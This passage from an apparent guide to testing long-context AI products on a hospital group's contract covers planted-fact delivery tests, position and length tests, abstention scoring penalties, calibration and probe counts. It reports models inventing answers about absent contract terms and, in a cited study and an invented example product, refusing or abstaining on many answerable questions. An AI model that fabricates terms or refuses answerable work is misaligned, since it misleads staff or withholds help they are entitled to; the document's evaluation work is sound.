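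In Roig's results, the length of input a model can handle depends heavily on the standard it has to meet. The table gives the longest of the three inputs at which each model met each of two standards. All five models accept at least 200,000 tokens.

| Model | At least 85% overall accuracy | Fabrication below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| GLM 4.6 | 128,000 | 32,000 |
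| GLM 4.7 | 32,000 | None of the three |
| Qwen3 235B | 32,000 | None of the three |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32,000 | None of the three |

If the measure is invented answers, GLM 4.6 is reliable up to only a quarter of the length that looks acceptable on overall accuracy. The thresholds are arbitrary, and Qwen3 Next misses the 10 per cent mark at 200,000 tokens by only a quarter of a percentage point.

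A large model with a long input can also do worse than a small one with a short input. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 58 per cent overall at 128,000 tokens, while a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights scored 79 per cent at 32,000. When a question needs only part of a file, selecting that part may therefore help more than paying for a larger model.

R&D World mentions forum posts that describe Gemini models getting worse once the input fills 15–20 per cent of the advertised context window, but users would see the same thing if a product cut the input without telling them.

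The hospital group's contract is 50 per cent longer than the longest input in Roig's study, and it falls within the range where Astra scored 100 per cent on MRCR. That score is encouraging if the user asks for the text of Annex F. It is less informative about the user's question on the termination fee, because an MRCR question identifies the item to find, while the user doesn't mention that an annex changes clause 12.

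## Which test documents and questions expose these failures before deployment?

Published scores measure how a model handles other people's documents, usually through its API. The hospital group needs to know whether the product its staff use passes page 455 to the model, and whether the model then applies it.

Ready-made tests can help with choosing a model. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes several, including LOONG, which has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, and AA-LCR, which has 100 human-written questions about document sets of around 100,000 tokens. But public test questions may have been in a model's training data, and Roig notes that simply paraphrasing a question can get it past the filters meant to keep it out. These tests also skip the step where a product takes in a file.

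The group can build its own test suite from the contract, some edited copies of it, and a set of questions with checked answers. Each test changes one thing, so a failure points to a likely cause.

| Test | What changes between runs | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The page of a planted fact, using the real product | Facts are missing beyond some page | Truncation, extraction or search |
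| Position | The place of one clause, with the whole text in the window | Right in some places, wrong in others | Position bias |
| Length | The amount of filler around fixed evidence | More errors as the filler grows | Length, or similar text in the filler |
| No document | Whether the model gets a document at all | Right answers without one | Stored knowledge, or questions that are easy to guess |
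| Altered copy | One term of the contract | The old or usual term | Stored knowledge |
| Absent items | Whether the contract contains the item | A specific answer about a missing item | Fabrication |
| Late amendment | Whether a later page changes an earlier one | The superseded term | The later page was missed or ignored |
| Full, head-only and evidence-only input | How much of the text the model gets | Depends on the combination | Missing text or poor reading |

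### Planting facts to test delivery

For the delivery test, someone adds a sentence to the contract every tenth of the way through, on pages 47, 94, 141 and so on, with the tenth on the last page, 469. Each sentence contains a number that appears nowhere else, such as "The spare key for the Larkfield plant room is in cabinet 7714." The tester uploads the file as staff would, on the same subscription plan and in the same format, and asks for each number in a new chat. (In a continuing chat, the model could repeat a number from an earlier reply.)

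If the product returns only the numbers from pages 47, 94 and 141, it has probably cut the file between pages 141 and 188, which would fit a limit of 110,000 tokens. A second copy with a different number on every page in that range would locate the cut. To rule out a failure by the model, the tester sends the same text through the API of a model with a large enough context window. If the model finds all ten numbers there, the product is losing the text.

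A search index can hide the fact that a document was cut. If the product gives the model the first 172 pages and searches the rest, it will probably find the sentence about the Larkfield key on any page. The tester should therefore also ask for all ten planted numbers in one request. If the product finds each number when asked for it separately but lists only four when asked for all ten, it is probably relying on search for the later pages.

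In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to find every fact a question needs than to find just one. Their questions each needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. A search that returned ten chunks found at least one of the facts for 82 per cent of the questions, but every fact for only 19 per cent.

The form of a planted fact also affects whether a model answers correctly. In the tests by Pottanigari and colleagues, either extracted text or page images, but not both, led to a right answer on 19–25 per cent of questions. A contract with scanned annexes therefore needs some planted facts in scans, tables and footnotes as well as in ordinary paragraphs.

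### Why a sentence that stands out is too easy

The sentence about the spare key is deliberately easy to find, because the delivery test should fail only when the text is missing. That also makes it a poor test of whether the model can use the text it has received.

Many published tests are just as easy. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) reproduces a prompt from RULER. The model is told that the text contains a "special magic number" and that a quiz about it will follow. It must then give the number for "abrasive-pathology", a phrase it can match without understanding anything around it.

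Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, argue that models can use word matches between the question and the text as a shortcut, and they built a test without them. In an example in this style from Banerjee and colleagues, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character can't eat brandade. The question and the sentence share no useful words, so the model has to know that brandade contains fish.

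A planted sentence can also stand out because it has nothing to do with its surroundings. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives this as a reason such sentences are easier to retrieve. It instead uses pairs of nearly identical claims about novels, written by people who had read the books. In *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, the model often found the planted sentence and added that it seemed out of place among documents about computer systems.

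Harder planted facts reveal differences that don't show up with easy ones. Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts among thousands of unrelated one-line facts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. Asking the models to cite their evidence made no measurable difference, because their scores were already almost perfect. With NoLiMa-style facts, the same request raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, so without it they must have been missing at least that share of the answers.

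Not every planted-fact test has this weakness. *You don't need long context* points out that in many of the planted-fact tests it used, the wording of the question and the fact has no clear overlap. A tester has to read a test's questions to see whether it has this weakness, rather than rely on its name.

A clause planted in the contract should read like the rest of the document and avoid the words of the question. "If the Customer brings this agreement to a close before its full term" is better than "termination fee" when the user will ask about leaving early. The contract should also contain similar clauses with different values. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar method with French clinical documents. The task is to decide whether a text contains a particular fact, and the false versions follow the same sentence pattern, such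 as 500 mg of oral tramadol in place of 200 mg of intravenous morphine. If the contract had separate late-delivery charges for four software modules, a wrong answer would often show which module's clause the model had used.

### Moving a clause and adding filler

To test whether a clause's position affects the answer, the tester takes a clause that makes sense anywhere in the contract and places it near page 47, page 235 or page 422, leaving everything else unchanged. The clause should not say "in this Annex" or depend on a nearby definition, because moving it would then change its meaning. The tester runs this test through the API with the whole contract in the context window, so that truncation can't affect the result.

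To test length, the tester keeps the evidence the same and adds pages from the group's other equipment lists. Pages added before the evidence don't change its distance from the question, while pages added between the evidence and the question increase that distance. If only the second arrangement causes errors, distance is more likely than length to be the problem. Someone has to check the added pages for a second possible answer, because a model that gives that answer hasn't necessarily misread anything.

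Both tests need many clauses. If a model is right four times in five and the tester uses 20 clauses in each place, a difference of four right answers between two places could easily be due to chance. With 100 clauses in each place, a difference of 12 would be much less likely to arise by chance.

Each answer also has to come from a separate trial. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's tests, GPT-5 mini got all ten stated facts right in one run and none right in another, and they calculated odds of about 1 in 90,000 that the difference was chance. But each set of ten answers came from a single reply to a 30-question quiz. One problem with the whole reply could make all ten answers wrong, so the calculation overstates the certainty.

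### Removing the document, then changing it

A model can answer a question about a contract correctly without using the contract. The simplest check is to ask the same questions with no file attached. If the contract is private, the model should decline to answer nearly all of them. If it answers many correctly, the questions may be too easy to guess, or the product may have saved details from an earlier chat.

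The next step is to change a term and ask again. If the contract requires payment within 30 days, which is common, the tester changes the period to 47 days wherever it appears and asks when payment is due. A model that answers 30 days has probably supplied the usual term. The new value should be unusual but believable, because a model could reasonably treat 47 years as a typing error. A reply of 47 days is correct even if it adds that the period is unusual.

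If the tester changes the percentage in Annex F from 40 to 35, the fee in year five becomes $700,000. The model can't know the original $800,000 from training, so if it still gives that answer, the old figure is probably still somewhere in the edited file, or the product is still using the old version. The tester should check both before blaming the model.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a comparable test in which the text contained a background fact that either agreed with common knowledge or contradicted it. When the fact contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell from 79 to 72 per cent for GLM-5.2, an open model, and from 28 to 8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained accurate but cited the right lines less often. Because the facts concerned general knowledge, the test measured how models handle contradictions but not how often they would replace an unusual payment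 term.

### Questions about things the contract doesn't contain

Both kinds of unanswerable question in Roig's RIKER test are easy to write for the contract. One kind is about a company the contract doesn't mention, such as "What discount does Northgate Diagnostics receive?" The other is about a detail it leaves out, such as "What interest applies if the termination fee is paid late?" Questions about missing details probably resemble users' mistakes more closely, because people usually ask about companies they deal with.

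If a test question is meant to have no answer, someone who knows the contract must confirm that the contract doesn't answer it, even in different terms. For example, a clause on "sums overdue" might set an interest rate that covers the termination fee without mentioning the fee. Neither the wording of the questions nor the length of the file should reveal which questions lack an answer.

Thirty such questions are enough to expose a serious problem, but a model that fabricates nothing in 30 attempts could still have a true fabrication rate of nearly 10 per cent. It would take about 300 attempts without a fabrication to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

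The tester needs to mix these questions with ones the contract does answer because, as Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for avoiding fabrication.

Banerjee and colleagues found a real example of this problem when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions that were each about one of eleven scientific papers. They gave it either the full papers or three retrieved paragraphs, and it scored about 0.6 overall either way. But it refused 37 per cent of the answerable questions with the paragraphs, compared with 18 per cent with the full papers. It made up for this on the 12 unanswerable questions, scoring 0.83 with the paragraphs and 0.58 with the full papers. Some of the correct refusals with the paragraphs probably happened only because the search had failed.

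### Putting the amendment in different places

The termination fee needs its own test, because a model that receives clause 12 has no obvious reason to look further. The tester can ask what leaving would cost in year five, using four copies of the contract:

- In the original, Annex F is on page 455.
- In another copy, Annex F comes directly after clause 12.
- A third copy leaves the annex on page 455 but begins clause 12 with "Subject to Annex F".
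- The last copy replaces the annex with one of similar length that doesn't affect the fee.

The answer is $800,000 for the first three copies and $2 million for the last. A model that fails only on the original can apply the annex, but only when the annex is nearby or the text refers to it. If it also fails when the two passages are next to each other, it is misreading the amendment or favouring the earlier statement, and a better search won't help.

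The tester should also ask what leaving would have cost in year two, when the fee was still $2 million. Otherwise, a model that always answers from the later passage would pass the test on the first three copies. A full suite needs about 20 amendments of different kinds, including some that replace a date, remove a duty or apply to only one site.

### Comparing full, head-only and evidence-only input

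The last comparison uses ordinary questions about the contract. The tester sends each question to the model three times through its API, once with the full text, once with only the first 110,000 tokens, and once with only the passages needed to answer it.

If the model answers correctly from the full text and from the evidence passages alone, but wrongly from the opening pages, missing text caused the error. If it is right with the evidence alone but wrong with the full text, it failed to find or use evidence it had. If it is wrong even with the evidence alone, it may have reasoned badly, but the reference answer or the choice of passages could also be wrong. If it is right only with the full text, the tester probably left out a needed passage, such as a definition.

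Pottanigari and colleagues made part of this comparison with Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 models, on documents of up to 50 pages. With extracted text, average accuracy was 56.4 per cent when the models had only the evidence pages and 57.1 per cent when they had the full document. With page images, the figures were 65.9 and 65.6 per cent. Better page selection would therefore have done little for overall accuracy on these documents. Between 36 and 53 per cent of the wrong answers were attempts to answer unanswerable questions. Gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others in an average, so a tester should also compare the results question by question.

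Asking for the page behind each answer helps to identify lucky guesses. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on news articles, GPT-OSS-120B answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited all the expected evidence for only 2 per cent. Some of the other citations may have been valid, since the same fact can appear in several articles. The request also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 21 points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 14, so testers should ask for pages only if the product will.

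### Five invented products

The table gives invented results for five products on the hospital group's contract. Products A and B use the same model. The first 110,000 tokens contain the answers to seven of the 20 ordinary questions. The last three rows come from tests on the full text through the programming interface.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts found one at a time in the product, of 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
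| Planted facts listed in one request in the product, of 10 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary questions right in the product, of 20 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Right with the full text | 18 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Right with the first 110,000 tokens | 7 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Right with the evidence only | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Right with no document | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Abstained with the full text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
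| Changed terms reported correctly, of 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Answers invented for absent items, of 30 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Late amendments applied, of 20 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

Product A cuts the file. Its model answers 18 questions correctly when given the full text, but in the product it does no better than when given only the opening pages. A different model wouldn't fix this unless it came with a larger input limit.

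Product B makes the same cut, but its search index recovers some of the missing text. The product finds each planted fact when a question names it, but only four when asked for all of them. The search also supplies the answers to six ordinary questions from later pages. Staff could use this product to look up a named item, but not to list every payment in the contract. It might still miss Annex F and give $2 million as the fee.

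Product C passes the text to its model, but the model uses it poorly. The model gets 19 questions right when given only the evidence and 12 when given the whole contract, and it misses most of the late amendments. The position and length tests can help identify the cause. If the model scored 17, 8 and 16 out of 20 with the clause near pages 47, 235 and 422, position bias would be the likely cause. If its scores were similar in all three places but fell as the filler grew, the group should try sending fewer pages.

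Product D looks as good as any on ordinary questions, but its model often answers with the terms that contracts usually contain. It gets eight questions right with no document, and 12 when given opening pages that contain the answers to only seven. When the tester changes the terms, the model reports only eight of 20 correctly, and it invents answers for more than half of the items absent from the contract. Product D got its 18 right answers partly because the contract was conventional, so it would be risky to use on a contract with unusual terms.

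Product E invents nothing, but it abstains on nine questions that the contract answers. Giving it only the evidence hardly reduces the abstentions, so the contract's length isn't causing them. The group should look for a strict instruction in the product's prompt and rerun the tests with a milder one.

### Checking summaries for errors and omissions

These tests all use questions with short answers, as do most ready-made ones. LongBench v2, for example, covers documents, long dialogues and computer code, but only with multiple-choice questions. A model can pass every test of this kind and still leave an important duty out of a summary, because each question indicates what to look for.

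To check a summary for accuracy, the tester splits it into single claims and looks for each one in the contract. "The supplier must provide support until 2031 and may raise prices once a year" contains two claims, and one may be true and the other false. The tester marks each claim as supported by the contract, contradicted by it, or absent from it.

To test for omissions, someone who knows the contract lists the points that any useful summary must include, with their page numbers. They should write the list before seeing the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence it. The length limit also has to leave room for every point, because a 100-word summary can't cover 20 points.

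Suppose the model writes 24 claims and the contract supports 23 of them, but the summary includes only 11 of the 20 required points. It includes six of the seven points from the first 172 pages but only five of the 13 from later pages. Someone who checked only accuracy would probably think the summary was excellent, although it leaves out most of the required points after page 172.

A summary may leave out the annexes because the product cut the file, because the model used late pages less, or because the model judged the annexes less important. To tell these apart, the tester can move the annexes to the front of a copy and ask for another summary. If the annexes now appear and the main clauses drop out, the cause was their position in the file. The delivery test then shows whether the product cut the late pages or the model used them less. If the summary still leaves out the annexes, the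 model is probably treating them as minor, and an instruction to cover them may help.

The accuracy check can miss an error about the termination fee. Clause 12 supports the statement "Leaving early costs $2 million", so a checker that reads only that clause will mark it as correct. The list of required points should include the reduction in Annex F so that the omission check catches the error.

### How far to trust an automated judge

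Checking hundreds of replies by hand is slow, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. Its reliability depends on the task, and the easiest task is checking a short reply against a known answer. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's study, the judge's verdict matched a human's on 59 of 60 such replies. With so few replies, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 9 per cent. The judge, GPT-5 mini, was also one of the four models under test, and 60 replies are too few to show whether it scored its own answers more generously.

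Other studies found lower agreement on harder decisions. The model that Joren and colleagues used to label texts as sufficient or insufficient matched human judgement 93 per cent of the time, and the judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used to detect abstention matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. For broader judgements, Roig cites a study in which scores from RAGAS, a popular set of automated measures for retrieval systems, correlated at only 0.55 with human ratings. He also cites work that identified 12 biases in model judges. Checking a summary claim by claim is closer to these harder tasks, especially when the evidence for a claim is spread over a long contract.

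When fabrication is rare, even a small error rate in the judge can distort the measured rate. Suppose a model invents an answer in 10 of 1,000 replies, and the judge mislabels 2 per cent of invented replies and 2 per cent of honest ones. It will flag nearly all of the 10 inventions, but also about 20 of the 990 honest replies. The measured fabrication rate will be about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and two-thirds of the flagged replies will be false alarms.

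A person can read the 30 flagged replies in about an hour and remove the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, because a judge that passes bad replies would make a poor product look safe. Where possible, the tester can avoid these errors by writing questions whose answer is a number, a date or a code, which an ordinary program can check.

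## How should answers be scored so that confident errors count?

Suppose two systems are asked the same 100 questions about a contract that contains all the answers. System A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 35. System A has the higher accuracy, but its users would receive six times as many wrong answers. About 8 per cent of the answers System B gives are wrong, compared with 30 per cent of System A's.

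### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so System A scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 and System B scores 60 − 3 × 5 = 45.

The formula makes t the break-even point. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

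p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because the −pt terms cancel. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2.

The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3, the value in the journal version. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score at any confidence above 67 per cent.

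| Threshold t | Penalty | System A | System B | A system that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 15 | 0 |

System A scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.4 points. Some studies use a different scale for the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. At t = 0.75, A would score −5 and B would score 11.25. Each score is a quarter of its value in the table, so the ranking stays the same.

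A company can set the penalty by dividing the harm of a wrong answer by the benefit of a right one, with both measured against getting no answer. If a right answer saves a contract manager 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 90 minutes to fix, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 90 per cent. The hospital group might use different penalties for different kinds of question, because a wrong termination fee could cost far more than a wrong office address.

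The penalty for a wrong answer can change which model scores best. On the satellite-image test questions that required a map, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than GPT-6 Astra but also far more wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, Sonnet leads by 47 points to 40 per 100 runs, but with a penalty of 3, Astra leads by 38 to 3.

### Telling the model the rule

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, a practice they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1.

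| Average score per question | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the scoring rule, and higher still when they also withheld any answer on which two attempts disagreed. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that an incentive can't improve a model's estimate of its own chances of being right. Real users also seldom state a penalty. A tester should therefore run the questions both as staff would type them, applying the penalty afterwards, and with the rule stated.

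Developers have begun to adopt such scoring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", which Kalai and colleagues describe as 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. That sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 per cent on every question, however serious the error. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour rank declining to answer below a right answer and above a wrong one, but do not assign points. Kalai and colleagues want the well-known tests to add penalties for wrong answers, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

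### Separate results for answerable questions and probes

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't remove the need to report unanswerable probes separately. Of the five fictional products tested on the hospital group's contract, product D got 18 of the 20 ordinary questions right from the full text and 2 wrong. Product E got 11 right and abstained on 9. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, D still leads by 12 points to 11. The ranking reverses on the 30 unanswerable probes, where D invented 17 answers and E invented none.

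Combining the two groups into one score also makes the ranking depend on how many probes the tester includes. Suppose a useless product replies "The contract does not say" to everything. It handles all 30 probes correctly and none of the 20 ordinary questions, so it scores 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. Product D scores 31, or 62 per cent. If the tester added 20 more probes and D fabricated at the same rate, the useless product would lead by 71 per cent to 57.

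A fair report gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the answerable questions, and the fabrication rate on the probes, which ask about missing terms. Someone who knows how often staff ask about missing terms can combine these figures into an overall rate of wrong answers. If a system gets 5 per cent of answerable questions wrong and fabricates on 10 per cent of probes, and one real question in ten has no answer, then 5.5 per cent of all questions will produce a wrong answer (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10).

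### Calibration error

System A answers every question, but the confidence it states for each answer might still be useful. Suppose it gives a percentage with each of its 100 answers, and a tester groups the answers by percentage.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 23 | 30% | 3 (13%) | 17 points |
| 50–74% | 12 | 65% | 7 (58%) | 7 points |
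| 75–89% | 25 | 82% | 21 (84%) | 2 points |
| 90% or more | 40 | 95% | 39 (97.5%) | 2.5 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For system A this is about 6 percentage points, or 0.06. Perfect calibration gives zero.

A low ECE doesn't mean few errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero. A model that is always right but reports 0 per cent has the worst possible score. ECE can also be low when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If system A had attached 70 per cent to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the percentages to decide which answers to check.

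Calibration measured on answerable questions may not hold when the answer is missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5's ECE on medical questions was 0.04 with all the original options and 0.60 with the right option removed. Removing that option took away no clinical facts, so the size of the jump may not carry over to contracts, but the result shows why a tester needs to measure calibration on probes as well.

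They also counted confident errors directly, as the share of all questions that a model got wrong while more than 80 per cent confident. When the right option was removed, GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but it made confident errors on only 18.6 per cent of questions, compared with 42.8 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-5 would be safer than GPT-4o only in a product that withheld low-confidence answers or showed users the model's confidence.

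### Error rate against share answered

A tester can set a confidence threshold and withhold every answer below it. Raising the threshold lowers the share of questions answered and, if the confidence is informative, the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other gives an error-against-coverage curve. These are four points on the curve for system A.

| Confidence required | Questions answered, of 100 | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong | Score with a penalty of 3 |
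|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | −20 |
| 50% | 77 | 67 | 10 | 13% | 37 |
| 75% | 65 | 60 | 5 | 8% | 45 |
| 90% | 40 | 39 | 1 | 2.5% | 36 |

At 75 per cent, system A has exactly the same results as system B. The two could be the same model with different settings, so choosing between them on a single score could mean rejecting a good model because of a threshold that takes a minute to change. Comparing products at the same share of questions answered avoids this.

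GPT-5's results on SimpleQA with and without the consistency check give two points on such a curve. Without the check, it answered 93 per cent of the questions, and about 47 per cent of its answers were wrong. With the check, it answered 56 per cent of the questions, and 25 per cent of its answers were wrong.

The error rate observed at a threshold can be lower than the true rate by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses questions with known answers to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the bound below a chosen limit. At the 75 per cent threshold, system A made 5 errors in 65 answers, a rate of 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 15.5 per cent. If the limit were 10 per cent, the tester would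 need more questions or a higher threshold. The guarantee depends on later questions resembling the ones in the test.

### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This works in any chat product, but the figure may barely vary. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 98.7 per cent on the unaltered medical questions, and it answered 49.8 per cent of them correctly.

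A tester can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence level with the success rate of past answers given with similar confidence, without reversing the order of the levels. This reduced ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The correction can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same stated confidence, and a new model needs a new correction.

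Token probabilities, which the model assigns to the tokens it writes, can differ greatly from the confidence it states. In the medical test with the right option removed, Llama 3 reported 97 per cent confidence on average, while its token probabilities averaged 28 per cent. GPT-4o's figures were close, at 86 and 88 per cent, but most of its choices were wrong, so the agreement didn't show that it was well calibrated. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't obtain them for GPT-5.

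These probabilities also depend on wording, since the probability of one answer is split between "$2 million" and "two million dollars". In long replies, they can become less reliable towards the end. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that the expected calibration error of average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of a reply to above 0.5 near the end. Binned calibration, which adjusts similar scores as a group, reversed the trend.

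Agreement between repeated answers can be used to estimate a model's confidence without token probabilities, but the model has to answer each question several times. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested up to 20 models on science questions with long written answers and found that agreement between final answers was well calibrated, while token probabilities were not.

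Semantic entropy is a more detailed measure of agreement. The software groups replies that mean the same thing, then calculates −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of replies in each group. Suppose a model answers the question about late interest ten times. Four replies give 8 per cent, three give 5 per cent, two give 4 per cent and one says that the contract sets no rate. The entropy is 1.28, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

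### How well the signals separate right from wrong

Researchers usually compare these signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested small models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

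| Model and questions | Study | Token probability | Word overlap between replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | *Does the Ranking Hold?* | 0.718 | 0.836 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TriviaQA | *Does the Ranking Hold?* | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | 0.664 | Not given | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* | 0.690 | Not given | 0.688 |

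Semantic entropy scored 0.691 in one study and 0.884 in the other for the same model and question set. Part of the difference may be chance, as the lower score comes from only 200 questions and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.499 to 0.859. That study also used compressed versions of the models, and the two studies calculate token-based confidence differently. On the medical questions, semantic entropy had no advantage over token probability, which needs only one reply.

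*BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own set of questions, against 0.825 for the best run of a method that combines 31 signals. Because the paper's purpose is to promote that method, the size of the gap needs independent confirmation. Together, the results give no reason to pick one signal from a published ranking and trust it on contracts.

Supplying text in the prompt makes a model's confidence harder to interpret. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five conditions that a good measure of uncertainty should meet when a prompt includes retrieved documents. None of the existing measures they tested met all five conditions or reliably estimated whether an answer was correct.

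Low confidence can still be a useful warning. In *AB-RAG* (2026), a retrieval system's high-confidence answers to TriviaQA questions matched the reference exactly 57.6 per cent of the time, and none of its 61 low-confidence answers did. On HotpotQA, the figures were 36.5 per cent and zero. The paper describes high-confidence answers as usually right, but by its own measure most of those on HotpotQA were not. (Exact matching rejects some correct answers that use different words.)

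The search's similarity scores are another signal. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) uses their pattern to estimate whether retrieval succeeded, in under a millisecond and before the model writes anything. It cites a study in which the gaps between scores were a better guide than their absolute size. In the contract, a search for the termination fee would find a strong match in clause 12, so the scores might look good even if the search missed Annex F.

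Most of this evidence comes from short questions or long replies rather than long documents. In a partial test, *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones. Accuracy fell on two of three question sets, and certainty at least fell with it, as it should. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) trained a detector that splits a text into chunks and combines the results. One layer of it can process 262,144 tokens, slightly less than the hospital group's contract. However, the detector had not been tested on texts longer than those in its own dataset, and it needs training for each subject area.

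The hospital group would therefore have to plot its own curve of error against coverage, using questions about long contracts. Even if the curve looked good, the group could still get the $2 million reply, because a model that wasn't given Annex F would probably repeat it every time.

### How many probes a release decision needs

If a system's true fabrication rate is r, the chance that it passes n independent probes without a fabrication is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for r gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 probes without a fabrication to support a limit of 1 per cent. A system with a higher rate would fabricate at least once in more than 95 per cent of 300-probe tests.

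When a test requires a perfect result, good systems often fail it by chance. A system with a true fabrication rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. A longer test can allow a few fabrications and still support the same claim.

| Fabrications allowed | Probes needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
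| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who finds one fabrication in 299 probes and then extends the test to 473 gives the system a second chance to pass, so the 95 per cent claim no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent, but questions about one document usually aren't. If the extraction program garbles a contract's annexes, a model may fail many questions about that contract for the same reason. A common approximation divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per document and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar results within a document tend to be. With 30 probes on each of 10 contracts and ρ = 0.1, the 300 probes count as about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to nearly 4. If the results within each contract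 were always the same, the 300 probes would count as 10, and the bound would be 26 per cent.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so it is safer to use many contracts with a few probes each. Asking one question in ten wordings adds little information. If staff will use the product on only one contract, the tester can concentrate on it, but the result won't be evidence about other contracts.

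### Splitting the results and testing again

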